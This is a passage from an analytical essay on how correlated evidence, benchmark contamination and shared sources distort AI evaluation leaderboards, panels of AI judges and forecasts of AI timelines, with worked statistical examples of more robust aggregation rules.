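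Presenting a panel with counter-evidence can identify some false agreement. When *Unanimously Wrong* retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the panel again, 14 to 27% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3 to 6% of the right ones. If 18% of unanimous answers are wrong, and 20% of the wrong answers and 4.4% of the right ones change, about half of the changed answers will have been wrong, so they are worth checking. But this method would miss the four out of five wrong answers that don't change.

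Human labels on a random sample can correct a panel's score for errors that all the judges share. Suppose a panel marks 10,000 of a model's answers and accepts 75%. Experts check a random 400 and find that the panel wrongly accepted 48 and wrongly rejected 16. The panel's score is therefore too high by an estimated (48 − 16)/400 = 8 points, so the corrected score is 67%, with a standard error of about 2.0 points. Using the 400 expert labels alone would give a standard error of about 2.4 points. Including the panel's marks therefore improves precision as much as collecting about 40% more expert labels would, and the panel's bias does not affect the expected value of the corrected score.

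Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The judges used to rank the newest models are often no more capable than those models.

The correction also has to be made separately for each model, as Kim and colleagues advise, because a judge's bias depends on which model it is grading. Ranking 20 models with 400 expert labels each would take 8,000 labels. The experts also have to agree on what counts as right. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators gave the same verdict on only 266 of 400 comparisons, so human labels are noisy too on matters of taste.

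## Forecasts of AI progress that rest on shared evidence

Experts can check an AI judge's verdicts right away, but it may take years before anyone can check a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. Until then, readers often treat agreement between forecasters as a sign that they are right. Agreement is weaker support when the forecasters relied on the same evidence, and some of the best-known AI forecasts share much of their evidence.

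### Ways to pool forecasts

Suppose five people each put the chance of an event at 70%. The mean and the median are both 70%, whatever the five have read. That figure is right if they all read the same report, but too low if each started from even odds and then found separate evidence. Evidence strong enough to move one person from even odds to 70% makes the odds 7 to 3, so five independent pieces of that strength make them (7/3)⁵ to 1, which is about 69 to 1, or 98.6%.

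Extremizing accounts for forecasters' separate evidence by moving the pooled probability away from 50%. The usual method multiplies the average log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by a factor above 1. If n forecasters start from even odds, and their evidence has normally distributed errors of equal size with correlation r, the correct factor is the effective number of sources, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). For five forecasters with r = 0.7 and average log odds equivalent to a probability of 70%, the factor is 1.32 and the pooled probability is 75%. Treating their evidence as independent would raise the factor to 5 and the pooled probability to 98.6%.

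A median protects against a few wild forecasts. If one of five people answers 2090 instead of 2030, the mean moves by 12 years and the median may not move at all. But if three of the five rely on the same wrong figure, the median will reflect that error.

Weighting forecasters by their record assumes that past accuracy carries over and that the record covers many separate events. The second assumption often fails for AI forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. One fast trend can settle dozens of questions in the same direction, so anyone who expected fast progress gets an excellent record from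 nearly a single observation. The shared underestimate doesn't prove that the groups used the same data, because fast progress would have surprised anyone who extrapolated from earlier years.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as their pooled estimate of its probability. A market can avoid counting evidence twice because a trader who sees that the price already reflects a report has no reason to trade on it, but a trader who can't tell why the price moved may count the report again.

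### The value of one more forecast

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies sources whose estimation errors have a joint distribution, mainly the normal case. It shows that a set of dependent sources gives the same information as a smaller number of independent ones, and it derives limits on the set's precision. The formula for the effective number of sources applies to the simplest case, where all errors have the same size and the same correlation.

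Take five forecasts of the year in which AI will reach some milestone, each with a standard error of three years. If their errors are independent, the mean has a standard error of 3/√5 = 1.3 years. If the errors correlate at 0.7, it is

3 × √((1 + 4 × 0.7)/5) = 2.6 years.

A 95% interval around the pooled date is then about ten years wide instead of five.

| Forecasts in the pool | Standard error in years |
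|---|---|
| One | 3.00 |
| Five, independent | 1.34 |
| Five, correlated at 0.7 | 2.62 |
| Ten, correlated at 0.7 | 2.56 |
| Unlimited, correlated at 0.7 | 2.51 |
| Five correlated at 0.7, plus an independent one with a standard error of five years | 2.32 |

Doubling the correlated panel from five to ten improves the standard error by less than three weeks. A single independent forecast helps more than any number of additional correlated ones, even though it is much less precise than each of them. (The last row weights the panel and the newcomer by the inverse of their variances.)

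Adding a correlated forecast can also make an average less precise. Suppose two forecasts have standard errors of 2.5 and 4 years. If they are independent, their simple average has a standard error of 2.4 years, slightly better than the first forecast alone. If their correlation is 0.7, the average has a standard error of 3.0 years, which is worse than the first forecast alone. The most precise weighted average then gives the first forecast a weight of 109% and the second −9%. If the less precise forecast is later than the other, the shared error probably makes both too late, and the best estimate is slightly earlier than either.

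Few people should use negative weights in practice, because they require a good estimate of the correlation. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* warns that the pooled result is quite sensitive to the assumed dependence. Most of the milestones in AI forecasts lie in the future, so there are hardly any errors from which to estimate the correlation, and it is better to trace the evidence each forecaster used.

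### METR and Anthropic behind the AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its AI timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

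The update compares six methods, whose dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028.

| Method | Main input | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's research taste | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating labour uplift | Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating automation levels | Anthropic's graph of its own research tasks | Late 2027 |
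| Uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | The index and, in one version, the same staff estimates | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | An assumption that better software alone can produce runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues name METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as their biggest single source. In it, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but readers cannot check how they follow from the evidence.

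Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measurement also starts with Anthropic's data, using the company's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice", but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to more complex work.

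Lifland and colleagues infer from these figures that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). The same calculation gives 1.3 when applied to the figure of 1.4 for all developers, so whether the report describes a dramatic or a modest acceleration depends on the data set.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Raising that chance from 4% to 50% requires new evidence that is 24 times as likely if the acceleration is real as if it isn't. Such a ratio is hard to justify from METR's report alone, given METR's own uncertainty. The group had other evidence, but much of it came from the same company.

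A leave-one-origin-out test would remove METR's assessment and everything that Anthropic reports about itself. That would eliminate the last method in the table and the automation graph, and probably the staff estimates too, since Anthropic's surveys supplied the main series for the group's previous forecast. The first method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and METR's estimate was used to judge which settings were plausible. Davidson's model would remain, but its result depends on the assumption of runaway progress. Anthropic may well be the best place to look for early acceleration, but an error in its figures would move most of the six dates the same way, so their closeness is weak evidence that the forecast is right.

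### Shared models and shared people

The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), has a similar weakness. It predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The forecast uses three methods, which rely on METR's time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

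The three methods gave similar dates, which the authors called a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. But each method only estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need. The same model then calculates when a company will have that much, so an error in this step would shift all three dates together.

The August forecast also records how the authors influenced one another. In its simplest version, coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, so growth from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly in deference to Eli Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. The predicted date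 is May 2028 with a five-month doubling time and November 2027 with 3.5 months. Deference therefore accounts for up to six months of the forecast, and averaging Kokotajlo's date with Lifland's counts part of Lifland's opinion twice.

The surveys are disputed. Anthropic's staff reported a typical uplift of 4 in April, while a METR study of software developers had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and considered it weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. AI Futures agrees that the staff probably overestimate, but argues that the trend would still be fast if the bias were constant. That is reasonable, but the bias may have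 grown if people became more enthusiastic about AI tools as the tools improved.

These links go back at least a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) judged that progress had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, because METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days instead of every 210. In a comment that month, Kokotajlo gave a median of the end of 2029 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The comment, which AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reproduces, mentions a conversation with Greenblatt the day before, recommends Greenblatt's view and broadly agrees with it. AI Futures Project has also worked directly with other forecasters. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published *Timelines Forecast* jointly with the company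 FutureSearch, so Lifland's and FutureSearch's forecasts from spring 2025 are not separate pieces of research.

### Sentinel, Metaculus and the expert panel

Other forecasts moved in the same direction in November. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported on the 19th that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The report came two weeks after METR's assessment and nine days after the AI Futures update.

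The timing is consistent with a reaction to either document or with an independent reading of the year's research results. Nuño Sempere, who runs Sentinel, also co-founded the forecasting team Samotsvety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Nuño Sempere*, and Lifland has helped lead that team. Opinions could have spread through shared colleagues, but the connection doesn't prove that any particular opinion did. Sempere is known for scepticism about high estimates of existential risk from AI, so the two groups don't simply think alike. An analyst who pools the two forecasts should try several correlations, including zero, and see how much the result changes.

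Dates sometimes rule out the possibility that one source influenced another. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. The survey in LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, so METR's November assessment could not have influenced the answers. It also could not have influenced the December 2025 forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which gave May 2033 as the date for AGI. Both groups could have used METR's time horizons, which had been public since March 2025.

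The older forecasts don't depend on METR's assessment, but they also leave out everything else that has happened since they were made. Asking the same panel again would update its answers but probably make them more dependent on the assessment, since many panellists will have read it by then. An organiser could limit this by asking panellists for a forecast before and after they read a major report, and recording both.

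### Markets that settle on a leaderboard

Some questions about AI are resolved using the same aggregates that forecasters use as evidence. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a set of play-money markets, includes bets on METR's time horizon, the FrontierMath leaderboard, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the top open model on Chatbot Arena. In the comments, one participant recommended an AI Futures update and noted that it relied on METR's time horizons. METR's measurements therefore reach these traders both directly and through the AI Futures Project, and they also determine who wins the time-horizon bets.

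The price of a prediction-market contract on a leaderboard result is an estimate of what the leaderboard will show. A trader who discovers that the leaderboard exaggerates a model's ability can make money by betting on the exaggerated score, which moves the price towards that score. More traders and larger stakes therefore make the market better at predicting the published score, but not at estimating the model's ability. Weighting forecasters by their record on leaderboard questions has the same effect.

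Correcting a benchmark's errors can matter to a forecast as much as the errors themselves, as FrontierMath shows. The rules for Manifold's markets on it date from December 2025, when the top scores were 40.7% on Tiers 1–3 and 18.8% on Tier 4. Traders later put the chance of each score reaching 80% in 2026 at about 99%. In between, Epoch AI corrected or removed faulty problems that might have kept any model from reaching 80% on the old version. The rules refer only to the top score on the leaderboard, so a trader who bet against 80% because of the errors could lose even if no model could have reached 80% on the original test.

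Nobody has repaired SWE-bench Verified, so it has the opposite problem. *AI and Its Consequences*, a list of predictions that takes many of its questions from Manifold, gave an 85% chance that a model would score over 90% on the benchmark by the end of August 2026. To score that high, a model would have to pass at least 33 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty, perhaps some of them from memory, so a high probability on this question is partly a forecast of contamination.

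It can be unclear which model a Chatbot Arena score belongs to. Manifold's contract on the top open model requires public weights. If a similar contract had existed in April 2025, and Meta's customised Llama 4 Maverick had come first instead of second, the person settling the contract would have had to decide whether the winner was an open model. None of these cases shows that anyone manipulated a leaderboard to win a bet.

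Another contract in the set pays out if Metaculus's estimated date for AGI is earlier than 2030 at any point in 2026. It would pay out even if the estimate returned to 2033 the next day, so its price can be high while most forecasters expect AGI much later. If Metaculus users took that price as evidence that AGI was near, they would be reacting to a prediction of their own forecasts.

A forecaster that learns from other forecasts can become less accurate, as Metaculus found with GPT-4.1. Its researchers optimised a prompt to bring the model's answers closer to the platform's community prediction. The new prompt matched that prediction better than the original did, but it was less accurate on about 350 live questions in autumn 2025, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 for the original. The researchers list several possible reasons, including out-of-date community predictions,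 but have not tested them.

### AI forecasters and their search engines

AI systems increasingly compete in the same forecasting contests as people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its ForecastBench test. De Neufville discloses working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. On Manifold, a comment signed by three Claude agents offered advice on the AI markets and promoted the agents' own market on when Anthropic would release a Claude model. Public forecasting pools can therefore include several copies of one model.

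AI forecasters can share a search service as well as a model. *Does Your Bot's Search Provider Matter?*, published by Metaculus in May 2026, compared search services over three seasons of its tournaments. No service gave a statistically significant advantage, and the best one changed from season to season. In a separate survey of 39 bot makers, the number of research services a bot used had a correlation of 0.42 with its score. Winners used 1.75 services on average, and the others used one.

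This is modest evidence for using more than one service. With 39 bots, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.65. Winners also made about four times as many model calls per question, so some of the benefit may come from greater effort. The comparison of services measured accuracy, not whether bots that share a service make the same mistakes, and two services with the same average accuracy could miss entirely different stories. Testing for shared mistakes would require comparing error correlations between pairs of bots that use the same service and pairs that use different ones, with every bot running the same model.

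Some bot makers already choose models for their independence. The developer of nostreambot, one of the best open-source bots, added xAI's Grok because its errors correlated weakly with those of the other models. The forecasting company Mantic built an experimental group of four models partly for the same reason. Models in such a group can still make the same error if they all read the same article.

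### Leakage from the future

The quickest way to test an AI forecaster is backtesting, which means asking it about events that have already happened and withholding everything published afterwards. The answer can still leak in through the model's training data, or through a web page that a search engine dates too early. Telling a model to ignore this information is not enough. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52% gap in accuracy scores when models were told to answer as if the outcome were unknown.

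Even slight leakage can decide a close comparison. Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Phan and colleagues reported 0.0934 for their AI system and 0.0952 for a human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions. If the system was really no better than the crowd, and a leaked answer brings a question's score down to about zero, leaks on 1.9% of the questions (0.0018/0.0952), or three or four of them, would produce the whole advantage. Before a final statistical adjustment, which the crowd's forecasts did not receive, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The result also failed to replicate on another set of questions.

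A later system, the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 on past questions from ForecastBench, slightly better than the median superforecaster's 0.111. Its developers checked for leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. If the leaks were spread at random, a forecaster that reads 20 results per question would see at least one leak on 28% of questions. The leaks are probably concentrated on a few questions, and many may reveal too little to help, but leaked answers on 2.7% of the questions would be enough to explain the lead.

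If several AI forecasters use the same search index, they will all find the same misdated page, so averaging their forecasts doesn't remove this problem. A backtest would make the whole panel look better than it is. Live questions avoid the leak, since nobody knows the outcome yet, but they take time to accumulate. The AIA Forecaster's developers ran a live test on 64 questions, and acknowledged that these were too few to tell their system apart from the market consensus.

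## What the cases share, and how aggregation rules respond

The seven cases described so far contain ten separate failures, and people discovered them in different ways.

| Case | Failure | Shared cause | Did the scores alone reveal it? | Who found it | Outside information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Two near-duplicate tests counted separately | A common ability or common flaws | Yes | Outside researchers | None |
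| SWE-bench Verified | Unfair tests and memorised answers | Public code in the training data | No | OpenAI, which helped build it | Engineers' reviews and probes of the models |
| Soofi S and GPQA Diamond | Test questions in the training data | One mislabelled file | No | Outsiders | The published training data |
| Chatbot Arena | Publication of only the best variants | Private testing | No | A competitor and academics | Anonymous models' answers about who made them |
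| FrontierMath | A hidden funder with most of the answers | One contract | No | Epoch AI disclosed it | The terms of the contract |
| Surgisphere | Data nobody could verify | One company's database | No | Outside researchers and journalists | Official death counts and hospitals' denials |
| Papers with Code | Closure | One owner | Yes, new results stopped | Users | None |
| Mercor | Stolen data | One infected software library | No | An outside company found the malware | Inspection of the software |
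| Panels of AI judges | The same wrong verdicts | Unknown, perhaps similar training data | No | Researchers | Human labels |
| Forecasts of AI progress | Evidence counted several times | Data from METR and Anthropic | No | The forecasters disclosed it | Their lists of inputs |

The published scores alone revealed only two of the ten failures, the overlap on the Open LLM Leaderboard and the end of Papers with Code. Finding the other eight required information that the scores do not contain. Outsiders discovered five of those eight, and people who had helped build the benchmark or had made the forecast disclosed the other three.

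The table cannot show how common such failures are, because it includes only those that someone discovered and documented. A company with secret training data could repeat the Soofi team's mistake without anyone noticing.

### Rigging a ranking

A rule that works only from scores will miss most of these failures, but it can limit how far a compromised source moves the result. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) measures that limit by treating a leaderboard as an election, where the datasets are voters that rank the models as candidates. A developer who trains a model on a dataset's questions is bribing that voter to put the model first. A rule's robustness is the smallest number of datasets a developer must train on to take first place overall.

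The researchers compared four rules. The mean and the median combine a model's scores directly. Mean win rate is the share of rivals that a model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. Pairwise majority puts a model first if it matches or beats every rival on at least half of the datasets. The researchers calculated the robustness for each model on two leaderboards, one for the 57 subjects of MMLU and one for the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH).

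| Rule | Median number of MMLU subjects (22 models) | Median number of BBH tasks (4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A small example shows why the win rate is so much harder to rig. Suppose that on each of 24 tasks the leader scores 75% and beats 95% of its rivals, while a middling model scores 50% and beats half of them. Training on a task lifts the middling model to 100% there. Under the mean, it is then 25 points ahead of the leader on every task it has trained on and 25 points behind on the rest, so 12 tasks are enough to draw level. Under the win rate, it is only 5 points ahead on the trained tasks, because the leader already beats nearly everyone, and 45 points behind on the others. It needs k tasks such that

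5k ≥ 45(24 − k),

which gives k ≥ 21.6, or 22 tasks.

The advantage is smaller for a model that is already close to the top. A runner-up that scores 74% and beats 94% of its rivals must train on one task to rank first under the mean and four under the win rate. On the real BBH leaderboard, training on five tasks or fewer would put about 44 of the 4,507 models first under the mean, about 22 under the win rate, and about 15 under pairwise majority. The medians in the table describe typical models, but developers of the strongest models have the most to gain from cheating.

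Gordienko and colleagues assume that only one developer cheats, that training on a dataset yields a perfect score on it, and that this training never lowers the model's other scores. They acknowledge that these assumptions favor the cheater. Soofi S, for example, scored only 43.4% on GPQA Diamond after training on reworded versions of its questions.

The study also makes the rules look safer than they are by assuming that a developer trains on each MMLU subject separately, although all 57 belong to one benchmark. The GPQA leak covered the whole test through a single file. If an MMLU leak did the same, a rule that could be defeated only by cheating on 45 subjects would offer no more protection than one that could be defeated by cheating on 16.

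The difficulty of the calculation does not protect a leaderboard either. Finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under the win rate, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. But the researchers found exact answers for both leaderboards with integer-programming software, and a developer could do the same.

### Win rates depend on the other models

A model's win rate can change when another model is added to the list. Suppose model X beats model Y on two of three datasets, so X has a win rate of 67% and Y has 33%. Then two weak models are added that lose to both on the first two datasets but finish between Y and X on the third. X beats all three rivals on two datasets and none on the third, so it stays at 67%. Y beats two of its three rivals on the first two datasets and all of them on the third, so it rises to 78% and takes the lead, although neither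 model's scores have changed. A company could therefore help one of its models by listing well-chosen weak variants, a tactic that the rigging study does not cover.

Win rates can also magnify small differences. If a tenth of all models score less than a point above a given model on some task, inflating that model's score by one point raises its win rate on the task by ten percentage points.

Stanford's HELM leaderboard first used win rates because its tests had different scales, which makes an average of raw scores hard to interpret. In 2025, its Capabilities edition switched to the mean score because a model's win rate depended on which other models were included and was sensitive to small changes in scores.

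Pairwise majority avoids the first problem for any two models because their comparison does not involve the other models. However, it can produce a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. This did not happen at the top of either leaderboard in the study.

### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not average scores. It assumes that each model has a single underlying ability and estimates the ability that best explains the model's scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

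score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

C_m is the model's ability, which is its value on the index, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, along with a noise level for each benchmark. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

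The index covers 41 benchmarks, and few models have been tested on all of them. Because the formula accounts for difficulty, missing an easy test doesn't lower a model's score, as it would in a plain average of available scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models, or about seven per model, so a single inflated score could matter.

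How much it matters depends on the slope. The reasoning test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and the machine-learning test WeirdML a slope of 0.08, and both have a difficulty of 145.4. Solving the formula for ability gives

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α,

where p is the score. If leaked questions raise a score from 50% to 60%, the implied ability rises by 1.9 points on ARC-AGI and by 5.1 on WeirdML.

Cheating on ARC-AGI can still raise a model's index value more than cheating on WeirdML, because the fit gives more weight to benchmarks with steep slopes. For benchmarks with equal noise and scores near 50%, the weight is proportional to the square of the slope, α². Suppose a model has taken eight benchmarks, four as steep as ARC-AGI, with 22% of the weight each, and four as shallow as WeirdML, with 3% each. If the other estimates are held fixed, the inflated score raises the model's index value by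 about 0.4 points on a steep benchmark and 0.2 on a shallow one.

In Epoch AI's table of scores up to mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 has 161.0, so a shift of 0.4 would be enough to reverse their order. The intervals around both scores run from about 158 to about 170, so that order was already uncertain.

If many models have trained on the same questions, the other estimates change too, and the fit underestimates the benchmark's difficulty. Each contaminated model then gains less than it would if it were the only one, and uncontaminated models are rated lower because the same scores count for less on a benchmark that appears easier.

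The noise levels provide some protection, because a benchmark whose scores fit the general pattern badly gets a higher noise estimate and therefore less weight. But a bad fit can have several causes. On SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. They considered this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code. The memorised answers that OpenAI later found could produce the same pattern.

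Ho and colleagues also looked for gaming directly. They estimated each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published results and once from benchmarks on which none had. The first estimate was 0.12 units higher on average, or roughly 3 points on the index's current scale. The difference was not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.1 to 0.37. But with only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the test could easily miss a real effect of that size.

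In a separate check, they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times. The estimated rate of progress was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95 of the trials, compared with 0.55 for the full set. This suggests that the estimate does not depend heavily on the choice of individual benchmarks, but it provides little evidence about shared causes, since a random draw will seldom remove every benchmark from one origin. The check also tested only the overall trend, not the order of the models.

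The index handles selective publication less well because it ignores missing scores, which helps a developer that publishes only flattering ones. Suppose a model's scores on ten equally informative benchmarks have independent errors of the same size, and the developer publishes the five with the luckiest errors. On average, those five are too high by 0.74 standard deviations of the error. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk in its *FAQ* and says that, to reduce it, the group runs some benchmarks itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad.

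The index has its own conflict of interest. It ranks Google's models, and according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the founding paper and members of DeepMind's safety team helped write it. Epoch AI says it has full rights over the index. It also publishes the code, so sceptics can recompute the ranking, leaving out any source they distrust.

### Weighting by distinctiveness

A bad fit lowers a benchmark's weight in the Epoch index. Other schemes instead give more weight to sources that differ from the rest, to avoid counting the same information twice. One of them, CRITIC, weights each component in proportion to its spread multiplied by the sum of 1 − r over the other components, where r is the correlation between the two. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) uses CRITIC to combine three measures of a benchmark's usefulness: how well it separates models, how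 far it is from saturation, and how widely strong models report it. The resulting weights are 33%, 36% and 32%, so using CRITIC instead of equal weights hardly matters there.

It would matter more for a set of overlapping benchmarks. Suppose three benchmarks have equal spread, the first two correlate at 0.96, and each of those correlates at 0.5 with the third. The sums are 0.54, 0.54 and 1.0, so the weights are 26%, 26% and 48%. Together, the two near-duplicates get about half the weight, which is appropriate if they measure the same thing.

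Now suppose some models have trained on the first benchmark's questions. Their inflated scores lower its correlation with its twin to 0.70 and with the third benchmark to 0.36. The weights become 33%, 28% and 40%. The contaminated benchmark gains weight because contamination made it less correlated with the other two.

In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) found the same effect in a simulation with real scores. The study sought a few benchmarks that predict a model's results on all the others. An entropy rule repeatedly adds the benchmark that is hardest to predict from those already chosen. A coverage rule adds the benchmark that most improves predictions of the rest.

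To simulate contamination, Smola picked one benchmark in each of three collections and raised the scores of a random 30% of models by a fifth of the benchmark's range. On MMLU, the inflation moved the chosen subject from last of 57 in the entropy rule's ranking to tenth in the median trial. In a collection of tests for text-embedding models, which convert text to numbers for search and similar tasks, the entropy rule put the inflated benchmark among its first five choices in 90% of trials. The coverage rules never put an inflated benchmark among their first five, and one of them moved the MMLU subject from third place to fourteenth.

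The simulation inflated scores on one benchmark at a time, for randomly chosen models. If a leak raised every model's score by the same amount, the correlations would not change and neither kind of rule would respond. If several benchmarks leaked to the same models, those benchmarks would correlate more strongly with one another. A coverage rule might then favour them, because each would predict the others better.

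Coverage rules also carry the opposite risk, because they tend to leave out a benchmark that measures a new ability and so predicts the old benchmarks poorly. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, an outlier penalty would have applied to IFEval first, because it overlapped least with the other tests.

To measure how much ignoring unfamiliar tests hurts prediction, Smola hid a whole group of related benchmarks from the selection. In two of the collections, the chosen benchmarks predicted the hidden group no better than randomly chosen ones did. Smola therefore advises adding a new kind of benchmark to the list of things to predict as soon as some models have scores on it.

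A correlation matrix cannot distinguish a new ability from a leak, so a low correlation should not automatically raise or lower a benchmark's weight. The matrix is more useful for deciding which benchmarks to check first, with a holdout or a review of the answer key. Until an unusual benchmark has been checked, the aggregator can publish the ranking both with and without it.

### Detecting copies through shared errors

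Correlations across whole benchmarks are weak evidence of where the scores came from, but individual errors can be stronger evidence. In 2009 Xin Luna Dong and colleagues published a method for detecting when one data source has copied from another. Two accurate sources often agree because both are right, but independent sources seldom make the same mistake, so shared errors suggest copying.

Suppose two sources answer four-option questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If they work independently, both are right on 0.8² = 64% of questions and share a wrong answer on 0.2²/3 = 1.3%. Now suppose one copies half its answers from the other and works out the rest itself.

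| Result on one question | Independent sources | One copies half its answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.0% | 72.0% | 1.125 |
| Same wrong answer | 1.3% | 10.7% | 8 |
| Different answers | 34.7% | 17.3% | 0.5 |

A shared mistake is eight times as likely if one source is copying, while a shared right answer is only 1.125 times as likely. It takes about 18 shared right answers to provide as much evidence as one shared mistake. If the two sources are both right on 70 of 100 questions, make the same mistake on 6 and differ on 24, the combined ratio is

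1.125⁷⁰ × 8⁶ × 0.5²⁴ ≈ 60,

so the results favour copying by about 60 to 1.

In practice the true answers are often unknown, so the method estimates the truth, the accuracy of each source and the probability of copying in turn, and repeats until the estimates settle. It then gives less weight to the votes of likely copiers instead of discarding them, because a copier may have checked some answers independently. In the example, a source known to copy half its answers would add about half a vote when it agreed with the original.

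Like the measures of shared errors between AI judges, the calculation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen and that the answer key is correct. A high ratio is therefore evidence of a common cause, which could be copying, similar training or a bad question.

An exact match between two published benchmark scores suggests a shared source, even when the score is correct. If repeated runs of a model vary with a standard deviation of one point, two independent runs reported to one decimal place will match only about 3% of the time. Matches are more likely on tests with few questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so its scores move in steps of about half a point, and two independent runs with the same variation would match about 14% of the time. One match on that test is weak evidence of a shared source, but if two leaderboards agree exactly on ten models in a row, they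 almost certainly took the scores from the same place.

### Averaging by origin

When it is known which sources share an origin, an aggregator can average within each origin first and then across origins. This removes a weakness that Ho and colleagues acknowledge in their method. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles its weight in their fit, although the questions are the same. Averaging by origin gives the two halves the combined weight of one benchmark.

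In this example, five of nine sources come from one origin, and the other four each come from a separate origin. All nine would report the same score if nothing had gone wrong. The table gives the resulting error in points when some sources are 8 points too high.

| Rule | One source from a separate origin is inflated | All five from the same origin are inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of nine sources | 0.9 | 4.4 |
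| Median of nine sources | 0 | 8 |
| Mean of five origin averages | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Median of five origin averages | 0 | 0 |

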